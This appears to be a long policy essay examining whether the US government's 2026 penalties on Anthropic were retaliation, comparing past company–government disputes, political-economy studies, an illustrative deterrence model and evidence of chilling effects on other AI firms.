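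In February 2025, the White House began excluding Associated Press journalists from the Oval Office and the president's plane because the agency still used the name Gulf of Mexico, which Trump had changed to Gulf of America. Officials openly gave this as the reason. In April, Judge Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee, ordered the White House to stop excluding the agency over its choice of words. In June, a D.C. Circuit panel suspended most of that order during the appeal. The majority, Judges Neomi Rao and Gregory Katsas, thought the president could probably choose which journalists to admit to such small, private spaces, even based on their views. Both judges later upheld the Pentagon's label on Anthropic.

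An official who admits excluding a critic over what the critic wrote may therefore still win in court if the critic loses only access. This is a good reason not to treat a lost meeting with the president like a ban.

### The unions that lost their claim

A hostile act by this administration is not necessarily retaliation. In March 2025, Trump issued an executive order ending collective bargaining for workers at many federal agencies, saying their work involved national security. Federal unions had been challenging his policies in court. In talking points released with the order, the White House complained about unions hostile to the president's agenda. The unions sued, arguing that the order punished them for speaking out.

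The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026). It found that, despite the talking points, the government would have issued the order even without the protected speech.

The order listed agencies rather than unions, so a union that had never criticised Trump still lost its bargaining rights if its members worked at a listed agency. This makes it more believable that the order had a reason unrelated to speech, although a president could also choose agencies because of their unions. Trump's February announcement about Anthropic, by contrast, named one company, insulted its staff, and applied to agencies with no role in national security. When the government cited the union case, Lin distinguished it by pointing to the insults and the inclusion of those agencies.

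The case also complicates the idea that the administration simply targets its critics. Trump openly disliked the unions and took something valuable from them, but the court found that he had a sufficient reason apart from their criticism. Counting the case as retaliation because the White House's remarks were hostile would make the pattern look stronger than the court's findings support.

### Safety advocates or critics

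The record fits the view that the administration punishes critics in general better than the view that it targets safety advocates. It imposed severe penalties on law firms and a university that had no part in the debate over AI, while Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported a slowdown and their companies kept their contracts. If hostility to AI safety were the main cause, the AI companies that called for restraint should have fared worse than the law firms and the university, but apart from Anthropic, they did not.

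However, the law firm orders don't prove that criticism caused the penalties against Anthropic. Those orders came from the White House, whereas Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the supply chain label three days before Trump announced anything, and he tied the threat to a contract clause. The Perkins Coie order makes it more believable that Trump would punish a critic, but it does much less to explain why Hegseth chose that label and that deadline.

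A third explanation, easily confused with the other two, is partisan. Officials may have disliked Anthropic because they saw it as a company of Democrats, and noticed its views on regulation mainly because those views confirmed that impression. Amodei gave this as one of the reasons in his leaked message. The companies that signed with the Pentagon had better political connections. Brockman, for example, had given $25 million to a political group that supports Trump.

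The best test would be a company that disagrees with Anthropic about regulation but criticises the administration as openly as Anthropic does. If officials banned its products too, AI safety would look irrelevant to the bans. No large AI developer is known to have done this. The opposite case would be a company with good Republican connections that campaigns for strict AI laws and avoids criticising anyone in government. Musk comes close, but his quarrel with Trump in 2025 and his other businesses make him an unusual example.

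In the two essays of November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on AI, and what happens to them over the next year may provide better evidence. Anthropic is excluded from Pentagon contracts, while OpenAI has a classified agreement. If OpenAI loses government work without having refused any use of its models or criticised any official, its support for limits will be a plausible reason. If OpenAI keeps its contracts and only Anthropic suffers again, the cause is more likely to be Anthropic's own history with the administration.

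Officials' private messages from February would be more useful than any of these comparisons. Complaints about SB 53 or the $20 million donation would support Amodei's explanation, while complaints only about his interviews would support Lin's. Power in Washington will soon shift, as Lotz noted, and a congressional committee under new leadership could demand the messages.

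## Earlier refusals by technology companies, in the United States and abroad

Technology companies were refusing governments long before Anthropic did, mostly over surveillance or military work. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, but no court or inspector made such a finding in seven of the best-known earlier disputes. In two of those disputes, the company or its executives alleged retaliation, but nobody fully tested the claims.

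| Finding | Case | Possible trigger | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation shown | None | | |
| Retaliation alleged but unproved | Qwest, 2001 | Declined a surveillance request | Allegedly withheld contracts |
| | Amazon, 2019 | Its founder owned a newspaper that the president disliked | Gave the JEDI cloud contract to Microsoft |
| Compulsion through courts or legal orders | Yahoo, 2007–08 | Refused to hand over users' communications | Won a court order and threatened daily fines |
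| | Apple, 2016 | Refused to help unlock an iPhone | Won a court order, then dropped the case |
| | Apple in the UK, 2025 | Offered encrypted storage that it could not read | Secretly ordered access |
| No penalty found | Google, 2018 | Left Project Maven, a military drone programme | Criticised the company, later gave it contracts |
| | Microsoft in Israel, 2025 | Cut off some services to a military unit | Nothing publicly known |

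### Qwest and the missing contracts

Joseph Nacchio ran Qwest, a telephone company in Denver that did secret work for the US government. On February 27, 2001, he met National Security Agency (NSA) officials to discuss Groundbreaker, a contract to upgrade the agency's computers. Nacchio later said they also asked Qwest to join a programme that the company's top lawyer considered illegal. The programme's details remain secret, but Nacchio's own lawyer said it involved collecting Americans' phone records without warrants. Qwest declined, and Nacchio claimed the government then withdrew a $200 million contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*.

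Nacchio made this claim while defending himself against charges of insider trading. He had sold Qwest shares in early 2001, shortly before the price collapsed, and he argued that he had expected secret contracts to make up for weak sales. This defense gave him a strong reason to exaggerate what Qwest had been about to win. A jury convicted him on 19 counts in April 2007, after the trial judge refused to admit evidence about the alleged retaliation.

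The NSA probably did ask Qwest for something. In his account of the meeting, James Payne, the former head of Qwest's government division, recalled Nacchio saying that it was a legal issue and that Qwest might take part if the agency found a lawful way to do it. The account is in unsealed court papers, covered in a Denver Post article that Gilmore (2007) reproduces in *NSA solicited illegal Qwest mass wiretaps right after Bush inauguration*. An unnamed official later told the New York Times that the NSA had wanted to single out only foreigners and that Qwest had misunderstood, which seems to concede that there was a request (emptywheel, *Did Nacchio Lie, or Just Misunderstand?*, 2007). The lead prosecutor called Nacchio's version "a lie", but may have been talking only about the lost contracts.

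The evidence on motive is contradictory. Prosecutors noted that Qwest was one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the Eagle Alliance, the group of companies that won Groundbreaker in July 2001. emptywheel's *Update on the Government’s Response to Nacchio* found it unclear whether the refusal had cost Qwest any of that business. A minor role in the alliance could have been worth much less than the contract Nacchio expected, but it suggests that the NSA had not blacklisted the company.

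Nacchio's lawyers relied on a government memorandum summarising interviews with the agency's own lawyers. The defence said the memorandum stated that the agency had denied Qwest any work as a direct result of the refusal. The government disavowed that statement after the defence pointed it out to the judge, according to a filing quoted in emptywheel's *The Prosecutors’ Response to Nacchio*. If accurate, the statement was close to an admission of retaliation. But it is hard to reconcile with Qwest's role in the Eagle Alliance, and the public version of the filing is partly blacked out.

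The courts never decided whether the NSA had punished Qwest, because that was irrelevant to whether Nacchio had broken the law. The Tenth Circuit (2008), the federal appeals court for Colorado and nearby states, held that the classified evidence could not clear him even if it proved everything he said. An executive who knows both good and bad secrets about a company has to disclose them or stop trading its shares. The panel ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly excluded an expert witness, but the conviction survived a later appeal. Prosecutors welcomed that outcome in a statement published by LawFuel.

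### Amazon and the JEDI contract

On October 25, 2019, the Pentagon awarded Microsoft the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon, the other finalist, sued, alleging that Donald Trump had pressed the Pentagon to reject its bid. Amazon's complaint did not involve a refusal, but the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, owned the Washington Post, whose coverage angered Trump during his first term.

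The best evidence comes from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020). Investigators interviewed 25 witnesses, including the people who scored the bids and the official who chose the winner, about possible White House influence. None said they had felt pressure for or against either company. Neither the White House nor the Pentagon's leaders knew who most of them were, which would have made it hard to pressure them.

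The investigators also examined a written claim by a former aide to Defence Secretary James Mattis that Trump called Mattis in the summer of 2018 and told him to "screw Amazon" out of a chance to bid. Mattis and other senior officials said they did not recall talking to Trump about the contract, Amazon or Bezos, Courthouse News reported. A White House aide had told the Pentagon's chief information officer in July 2019 that Trump "was not engaging anyone on the topic", according to Defense One's *DOD watchdog finds no political interference in $10B JEDI award* (2020).

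But the inspector general couldn't investigate fully. Pentagon lawyers, citing a presidential privilege, told several witnesses not to answer questions about communications with the White House. The White House offered written answers without promising how many questions it would allow, and the investigators declined. They also did not judge whether Microsoft's bid was better. Their findings make it unlikely that anyone gave the evaluators a direct order, but are much weaker evidence about what Trump told the Pentagon's leaders.

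Amazon had some success in court. In February 2020 a judge stopped work on the JEDI contract because the Pentagon had probably made a mistake in evaluating part of Microsoft's proposal. The judge made no finding of bias, and the Pentagon chose Microsoft again in September after a new evaluation. In April 2021 the court refused to dismiss Amazon's claim of political interference, according to Shepardson (2021), *U.S. judge declines to dismiss Amazon allegations Trump interfered in JEDI contract*. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Didn’t Waive Trump Bias Claim in $10B JEDI Contract Case* (2021) reports that the court rejected the government's argument that Amazon had raised the claim too late. The court did not decide whether interference had occurred.

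The Pentagon cancelled JEDI on July 6, 2021, before anyone had to testify about Trump. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI, Looks to New Cloud Contract* reported that the Pentagon said the contract no longer met its needs. ETCentric's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI, Reveals New Cloud Initiative* reported that it had warned Congress in January that it might cancel if the court agreed to hear the claim about Trump, because the lawsuit would take too long. Joe Biden was president by July, so officials had little reason to protect Trump, but the cancellation left the claim untested. Amazon later won a share of the replacement contract.

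The JEDI evaluators had more protection from politics than the officials who assessed Anthropic. The White House did not know the identities of most of the JEDI evaluators, and they compared bids against criteria published in advance. Emil Michael wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic while he was negotiating with the company and after Pete Hegseth had announced the result.

### Yahoo's secret court case

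A government that mainly wants a company's help can ask a court to compel it. The Protect America Act of 2007 let US intelligence agencies demand communications from internet companies without a warrant for each target, if they reasonably believed the target was abroad. Yahoo refused, arguing that the demands violated its users' Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. The government took the dispute to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, and the court ordered Yahoo to comply.

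Yahoo appealed, and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 for each day it refused to comply, according to The Week's *Yahoo was told to give user data to U.S. government*. ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government* describes a May 2008 document that proposed doubling the fine every week. The fine would have been $1.75 million for the first week, and the total would have passed $1.7 billion after ten weeks. Yahoo began handing over data while its appeal continued, and lost the appeal in August 2008.

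The fines were a way to compel Yahoo to obey a court order, not a penalty for challenging the law, and they would have stopped once it complied. There is no sign that the government punished Yahoo afterwards for fighting. But the government did use its victory to persuade other technology companies to hand over data, showing them documents from the case with the court's permission, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*.

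### Apple's refusals in the United States and Britain

Apple's dispute with the FBI is the closest earlier parallel to a demand that an AI company remove a safeguard from its model. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people, the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this protection, so that the FBI could try every combination.

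Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused in an open letter, arguing that such software would endanger every iPhone owner. The company also told the court that making its engineers write the code would be compelled speech. EFF and FIRE later made a similar argument about Claude's safeguards. Justice Department lawyers replied that Apple seemed to be protecting its business model and its brand. Trump, then a presidential candidate who held no office, called for a boycott of Apple but could not enforce one.

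No court resolved the dispute. The day before a hearing in March, the government asked for a delay, and a week later it dropped the case because an outside firm had opened the phone. In a drug case in Brooklyn, another judge had already refused to order Apple to help, finding that the eighteenth-century law the government relied on did not authorize such an order.

In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that FBI officials had not misled anyone by saying they needed Apple's help, but that parts of the bureau had failed to talk to each other while an outside firm was already close to a solution. One senior official suspected that a colleague did not want a technical solution because he hoped for a court ruling against Apple. If that was true, it would be a motive for suing even though the FBI might have managed without Apple, but the aim would still have been to get help with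 future phones. Apple is not known to have lost any government business over its refusal.

Britain went further in January 2025, when the Home Office reportedly gave Apple a secret order to provide access to encrypted data that customers stored online. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection encrypts this data so that even Apple cannot read it. British law lets ministers issue such orders with a judge's approval, and generally forbids companies from revealing that they have received one. The public learned of this order through a leak to the Washington Post.

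Apple didn't build a way in. In February it stopped offering the feature to new UK users and said existing users would eventually have to turn it off. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Newspapers reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order, this time covering only British users.

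The British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access, and no evidence has emerged that it also wanted to punish the company. But Apple's British customers lost a safety feature, and no court decided in public whether the government was entitled to demand access. Withdrawing a product to avoid changing it can hurt a company even if no official intends a penalty.

### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

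Google's experience after 2018 is the best evidence that an AI company can refuse US military work and recover. In September 2017, Google signed a contract through an intermediary, ECS Federal, to work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of Google employees protested when they learned of it. On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

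Google gave up a contract that executives had played down as a $9 million deal but that the company expected to grow to $250 million a year, The Intercept (2018) found. Amazon and Microsoft later won about $50 million in similar contracts, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*. Google's loss of income was a normal result of leaving a market.

Officials were openly annoyed. At a Senate hearing in March 2019, acting Defence Secretary Patrick Shanahan complained of Google's "lack of support for the Department of Defense" (Doubleday, 2019, *Acting SECDEF rebukes Google's 'lack of support' for DOD*). General Joseph Dunford, the country's top military officer, said that Google's work in China directly benefited the Chinese military. Senator Josh Hawley called Google "supposedly an American company". But when Hawley suggested that Google was refusing to work with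 the Pentagon, Shanahan answered that he hadn't heard the word "refuse" (transcript from Senator Hawley's office, 2019, *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing*).

No formal penalty is known to have followed. In May 2020, while Trump was still president, Google won a Pentagon cloud contract worth at least $1 million (Washington Technology, *Is Google laying a marker with new DOD cloud pact?*, 2020). In December 2022, it won a share of the $9 billion contract that replaced JEDI, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle (Copp and O'Brien, 2022).

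Google still had its limits in place when the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2022. After Maven, it had published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms, and it removed that pledge only in February 2025, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The contract counts against the idea that US governments habitually punish AI companies for stating limits, though it was for cloud computing and came from Biden's administration.

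Google also did less than Anthropic to frustrate the Pentagon. It let the Maven contract run for nine more months, and other companies could take over the work. It did not try to restrict how the military used a product already on its classified systems, and Google's managers did not campaign against the Pentagon's policies. Any of these differences might explain why Google faced only criticism.

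### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a military customer, which the Pentagon later said it feared Anthropic would do. That August, the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had stored recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review and announced on September 25 that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It said its own business records, which it had checked without reading the customer's data, supported parts of the Guardian's report.

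Israel is not known to have penalised Microsoft. The unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere before the announcement, and an Israeli official said the decision would not harm the military's capabilities. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with Israel, including cybersecurity work. A small country that relies heavily on American technology may be less free to retaliate against such a supplier than the US government is.

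The case also bears on why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. About seven months after Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit, the Pentagon announced that Microsoft would supply AI to its classified networks. Anthropic, which had never cut off a military customer, remained excluded. If officials had mainly feared that a supplier might enforce its own rules against a military, they should have worried about Microsoft too. They may have reasoned that Microsoft would treat its own country's military differently, or that its agreement with the Pentagon ruled out a cutoff.

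### Statistical studies of political penalties

Economists have looked for political favour and punishment in much larger groups of firms, though not for penalties on AI companies that keep safety limits. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Veljko Fotak and colleagues studied about 7,000 requests from listed companies for exemption from Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials approved roughly 15 percent. The researchers compared these decisions with each company's past political donations, allowing for other differences between firms.

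An increase of one standard deviation in donations to Republicans was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in the chance of approval, and the same increase in donations to Democrats with a drop of more than three points. These are large effects, since the average chance was only 15 percent. Fotak and colleagues concluded that the administration had used the exemptions to reward its friends and punish its enemies.

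An earlier study by Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So examined government contracts more directly. They sorted large US companies by their board members' party ties and compared the contracts each group won before and after Republicans took control of Congress in the 1994 elections. Companies with Republican ties gained business and those with Democratic ties lost it. The pattern therefore predates Trump, and it appeared while a Democratic president still ran the federal agencies.

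Both studies support a partisan explanation of Anthropic's troubles better than one based on safety. A donation or a former senator on the board shows which side a company is on, whereas a refusal to allow mass surveillance may annoy officials of either party. The companies on the losing side missed out on favours and sales, a much milder penalty than a government-wide ban. A statistical pattern across thousands of decisions can't establish why officials made any one of them.

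### Refusals and penalties that stay secret

The seven famous cases can't show how often governments punish companies that refuse them, because most became public through unusual events. Nacchio's claim emerged because he was on trial and a newspaper asked the court to unseal his filings. The British order to Apple leaked. For years, the public knew little or nothing about Yahoo's refusal, one of the most important. The surveillance court of review published an edited version of its Yahoo ruling in January 2009, but officials didn't declassify more of the record until September 2014, according to the ODNI (2014), the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo says US government threatened $250,000-a-day fines to get user data* reported that Yahoo then prepared to release nearly 1,500 pages.

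Such a list can greatly overstate how often governments punish companies that refuse them, because punishments make news. Suppose 100 companies refuse a government request and officials punish 10 of them. Reporters hear about eight of the punished companies but only five of the other 90. A list of those 13 cases would show a punishment rate of 62 percent, when the true rate was 10 percent.

Officials can also punish a company quietly, by not renewing its contract and giving no reason. Suppose they do this to 40 of the 100 companies, and reporters hear about four of those and 12 of the other 60. Punishment then appears in a quarter of the published cases, although the true rate is 40 percent. Some of the 40 companies may not know they were punished, and others may suspect it but say nothing because they hope to win the next contract. The count also leaves out companies that give in for fear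 of a penalty.

Nobody knows which of these errors is larger. Employees have been one of the few sources of information about refusals, and they may now be providing less of it. A former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes protests harder to organise. A researcher at Google DeepMind, who asked not to be named, said that many colleagues did not know about the company's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon.

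A fair count would start from the government's contract files instead of news reports. An inspector general could list every AI supplier that negotiated with the Pentagon over several years and compare what later happened to the contracts of those that objected to a term and those that didn't. Officials could still leave their real reasons out of the files, and the JEDI investigation showed that the White House can keep an inspector from asking about them. But the comparison would at least include companies that refused privately.

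## Whether one punishment changes what other companies do

Eight law firms made deals with Donald Trump in 2025 before he had issued any order against them. They most likely settled because they feared a penalty, but a list of his penalties would not include them. Something similar could be happening among AI companies. If the measures against Anthropic persuaded its rivals to drop their own safety limits, further punishments would be rare because the government would seldom need them.

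### How a single penalty can move many companies

The figures in this example are invented. Larkfield, the imaginary AI developer, earns 100 a year, including 2 from sales to the army and 15 from sales to defence contractors. Its contracts forbid mass surveillance, and the army wants that ban removed. Removing it would cost Larkfield 4, because some customers and staff would leave.

If the army can only stop buying, refusing costs Larkfield 2. That is less than 4, so the company keeps the ban. But the government might also order a secondary boycott, which would cost Larkfield the 15 it earns from contractors. If the chance of a boycott is p, the expected cost of refusing is 2 + 15p, which is more than 4 when p exceeds 2/15, or about 13%.

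| Chance of a boycott | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost if a court would halve the boycott's damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 2.75 | 2.38 |
| 25% | 5.75 | 3.88 |
| 50% | 9.50 | 5.75 |

Larkfield's managers have to guess p, and what happens to other companies affects their guess. If they have never seen a government boycott a supplier over its contract terms, they might put the chance at 1%, which makes refusing cost 2.15. After they see it happen to a competitor, they might put the chance at 25%. Refusing then costs 5.75, so they give in, even though the law, the product and the army's request have not changed.

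Suppose that 20 companies have Larkfield's finances and all of them refuse to change their contracts. The government boycotts one, and the other 19 give in. Someone who counted penalties would find one company in 20 punished, and would find no further cases in later years because nobody was still refusing. They would miss the 19 companies that changed their contracts.

The result depends heavily on how much a company earns from contractors. If Larkfield earned only 1 from them, refusing would cost 3 even if a boycott were certain, so it would keep its ban. The result also depends on what a company expects from the courts. At a 25% chance of a boycott, Larkfield gives in if it expects to bear the full damage but narrowly holds out if it expects a judge to halve the damage. Judge Rita Lin suspended the broadest measures against Anthropic 27 days after Pete Hegseth announced the boycott. That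 should have reassured other companies, though the D.C. Circuit's September ruling should have worried them, at least about exclusion from Pentagon work.

Criticism should be easier to deter than a safety limit, because a company loses little by staying silent. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive writes articles attacking the army's plans, and the company would lose 0.1 if the articles stopped. Silence is the better choice if the articles raise the chance of a boycott by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

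Managers consider more than expected profits and losses. Some would keep a limit that loses money because they think it is right, and others would give in early because their company could not survive a boycott, even an unlikely one. Companies also have to guess what the government was punishing, and they will sign the clause if they think it was Anthropic's refusal, or stay quiet if they think it was Anthropic's public statements.

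### What the measures cost Anthropic

Other companies can learn how much a boycott hurts from the early damage to Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody disputed that defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude before the March injunction, and that many were looking to end it. A partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic said that the business customers who contacted it expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and investors raised similar concerns.

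Besides estimating billions in lost revenue for 2026, Anthropic told the court that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-connected clients if all the measures stayed in force. The wide range suggests that the company didn't know how contractors would respond.

By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon had a reason to make the change look quick and easy.

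Judging by its overall results, however, Anthropic does not appear to be in trouble. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue had grown by about 144% in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the government acted.

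Anthropic's growth slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, and it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million. Neither change is good evidence that the ban harmed the company. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to expensive computing power bought on short-term contracts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggested several ordinary causes for the slowdown, including unpopular Claude models, a strong competing model from OpenAI, customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

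But these figures can't show that the ban was harmless either. An injunction suspended the president's order and the boycott for nearly all of the two quarters, so the results show how Anthropic did without the measures it feared most. Its estimate of billions in losses assumed those measures would stay in force, so the estimate hasn't been tested.

Fast growth can also hide a large loss. If the dispute with the Pentagon had cost Anthropic $1 billion in third-quarter revenue, then without it revenue would have been $18 billion, and growth would have been about 55% instead of 47%. Nobody could detect that loss from total revenue, because nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without the dispute.

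Anthropic may also have had more customers than it could serve, since it was paying extra for computing power at short notice. It could then have sold a departing contractor's capacity to another customer. In that case the dispute would have cost it little, but only because demand for AI was unusually strong that year.

No court suspended the Section 4713 label, but the Pentagon was still phasing Claude out during these two quarters. Contractors had until early September to confirm that they had stopped using it for Pentagon work. Anthropic's growth up to then is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with complete exclusion. Its direct loss was small because the Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $25 million a quarter, or roughly 0.15% of third-quarter revenue. For a company a hundredth of Anthropic's size, the same agreement would be about 15% of revenue. Anthropic also had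 $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so, unlike most other suppliers, it could afford a long court case.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described the dispute again when it prepared to sell shares to the public. In court it had gained from making the harm look serious, but investors would pay more for a company that seemed less risky. But a company that hides a risk from investors can be sued if the risk comes true, so its lawyers tend to disclose everything.

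Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February order and the supply chain label, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. The company still described the losses only as possible, although the dispute had lasted about seven months.

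Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, described a further warning that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. Customers might delay purchases, buy nothing, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Punishment could therefore deter even a company that expects to win in court, because it may lose customers while it waits and a judgment in its favour won't necessarily bring them back.

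The warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies routinely tell investors that changes in government policy could hurt them (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows*, 2026). But Anthropic's were unusually specific. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Visa decisions could hurt even an AI company that has no government contracts, because these companies recruit researchers from all over the world.

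### Who says they are afraid

The exclusion also burdened companies that had no dispute with the Pentagon. Four technology trade groups described this burden in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit on April 22. Their members use Claude to write code that goes into other products, and often can't tell which lines it wrote. Since the exclusion covers anything a contractor uses to perform a Pentagon contract, a firm that never sold Claude to the military may still have to search its products for code Claude wrote.

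The Pentagon's March memorandum gave contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had complied, but the trade groups said that in practice officials wanted contractors to start within days or weeks. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only a temporary one in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". Some of the groups' members expected to need at least six months to replace Claude, and many had found no workable substitute for some tasks. This was happening nearly a month after Lin's injunction because the Section 4713 label was still in force.

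Costs like these could spread the deterrent effect without further government action. A contractor that has spent six months removing one AI supplier will probably consider whether officials might ban the next one too before choosing it. A developer known for refusing the government's terms then looks risky and may lose sales, even though nobody has ordered a boycott.

The trade groups also warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. If a company stopped selling to the government instead of dropping its safety limits, the military would lose a supplier.

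TechNet and the other groups have an obvious interest in the case, because their members would have to pay to replace Claude and want the Pentagon to keep buying their own products on standard commercial terms. The brief reports terminated contracts and frozen partnerships but doesn't name the companies or total their losses. It also lets members object without identifying themselves, which frightened companies might well prefer, but companies often lobby through trade groups when they have nothing to fear.

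Lin also cited a brief by 38 employees of major AI companies, who argued that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology and how others could misuse it. Their willingness to sign a court filing against the defence secretary is some evidence against a severe chill, but they may still be right about colleagues who said nothing. They are also not neutral observers, because many of them work for companies that compete for the same contracts or could face the same demands.

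That part of Lin's order is headed with the claim that the measures "Have Chilled Speech", but it describes fears and risks and identifies nobody who stopped speaking. She didn't need to identify anyone, because the legal test is only whether the measures would deter someone of ordinary firmness from speaking. Her ruling therefore supports the claim that the measures were frightening enough to silence people, but it doesn't establish that they did.

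### Whether companies have changed their behaviour

The strongest sign of deterrence is that several large AI companies accepted the all-lawful-uses clause after Anthropic refused it, and none is known to have also refused. But xAI had agreed to the clause before Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, so the penalties can't have persuaded it. Hegseth had also made the clause compulsory in January, so companies that wanted military business had a reason to accept it even if they expected no punishment for refusing.

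OpenAI worked out its deal during the four days when officials were threatening Anthropic, so the threat may have pushed OpenAI to agree. But within days OpenAI reopened the agreement to add a restriction on surveillance, which a company acting mainly out of fear would have been unlikely to do.

Google is a better candidate because it signed about two months after the penalties and reportedly conceded more than OpenAI had. The penalties may have made Google concede more than it otherwise would have, but it was already moving towards military work, having dropped its pledge against AI weapons a year before the Anthropic dispute.

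A researcher could help answer this question by comparing each AI company's published usage policy from January 2026 with its policy from the end of that year, to see whether the companies that earn most from defence contractors loosened theirs most. If fear of a boycott by those contractors was the cause, a company that sells mainly to consumers should have changed its policy little. If all the companies loosened their policies by similar amounts, competition for customers would be a more likely explanation. The researcher would also need to check private contracts, because a company can keep a strict public policy and quietly waive it for the military.

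There is less sign that AI leaders stopped talking about safety. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported a slowdown in September, seven months after the penalties. They had little to lose by staying silent, so they presumably thought that calling for a slowdown was very unlikely to bring a boycott. But they were arguing about how fast AI should advance, while Dario Amodei had attacked the Pentagon's contract terms. The government would also find their companies hard to replace, so leaders of smaller firms might not feel as safe.

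Amodei apologized for his leaked message, but Anthropic otherwise mostly carried on as before and never signed the clause. The day before the trade groups filed their brief, Trump said Anthropic was shaping up and a deal with the Pentagon was possible, according to a CNBC headline that the brief cites. A government that wants to deter other companies has a reason to say such things, because a penalty is more persuasive if companies believe they can end it by behaving better.

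Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue, according to Stanciuc. Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), concluded that the company had "no plans of changing its behavior".

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The simpler explanation is that a company trying to sell shares has reason to sound ordinary, though caution about the government could also explain it. He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless its competitors did. But about a month later, Anthropic delayed its next model on its own.

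The penalties may have deterred other companies even though Anthropic persisted. Anthropic had already lost its Pentagon business, so it had less to lose by refusing again than a competitor would have by refusing for the first time. It had also told the court that its limits were essential to its purpose, and a company that cares less about its limits might have given in.

### What a company can gain by refusing

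A company that refuses to give in may attract customers, staff or allies, which could offset some of its losses. Anthropic found allies, including its competitors' employees and former security officials. Supporters can't replace lost sales, but they make it harder for a government to act again, because it has to answer a whole industry instead of one supplier.

The evidence about staff is mostly indirect. The employee protests at Google in 2018 and 2026 suggest that AI companies that drop their limits risk losing people who are hard to replace, and that companies that keep their limits may find it easier to hire those people. But signing a petition is much easier than changing jobs. It would be better to compare how many researchers moved to Anthropic from companies that accepted the clause with how many did so the year before.

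Customers are the most valuable possible gain and the hardest to measure. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after it refused the Pentagon, and investors later bought $81 billion of its shares. Some customers may have trusted the company more for refusing. But its revenue had also multiplied over the previous year, probably more because of what its models could do. The revenue total doesn't separate customers who admired the refusal from those who wanted a better tool for writing software. Anthropic also warned investors that the dispute could drive customers away.

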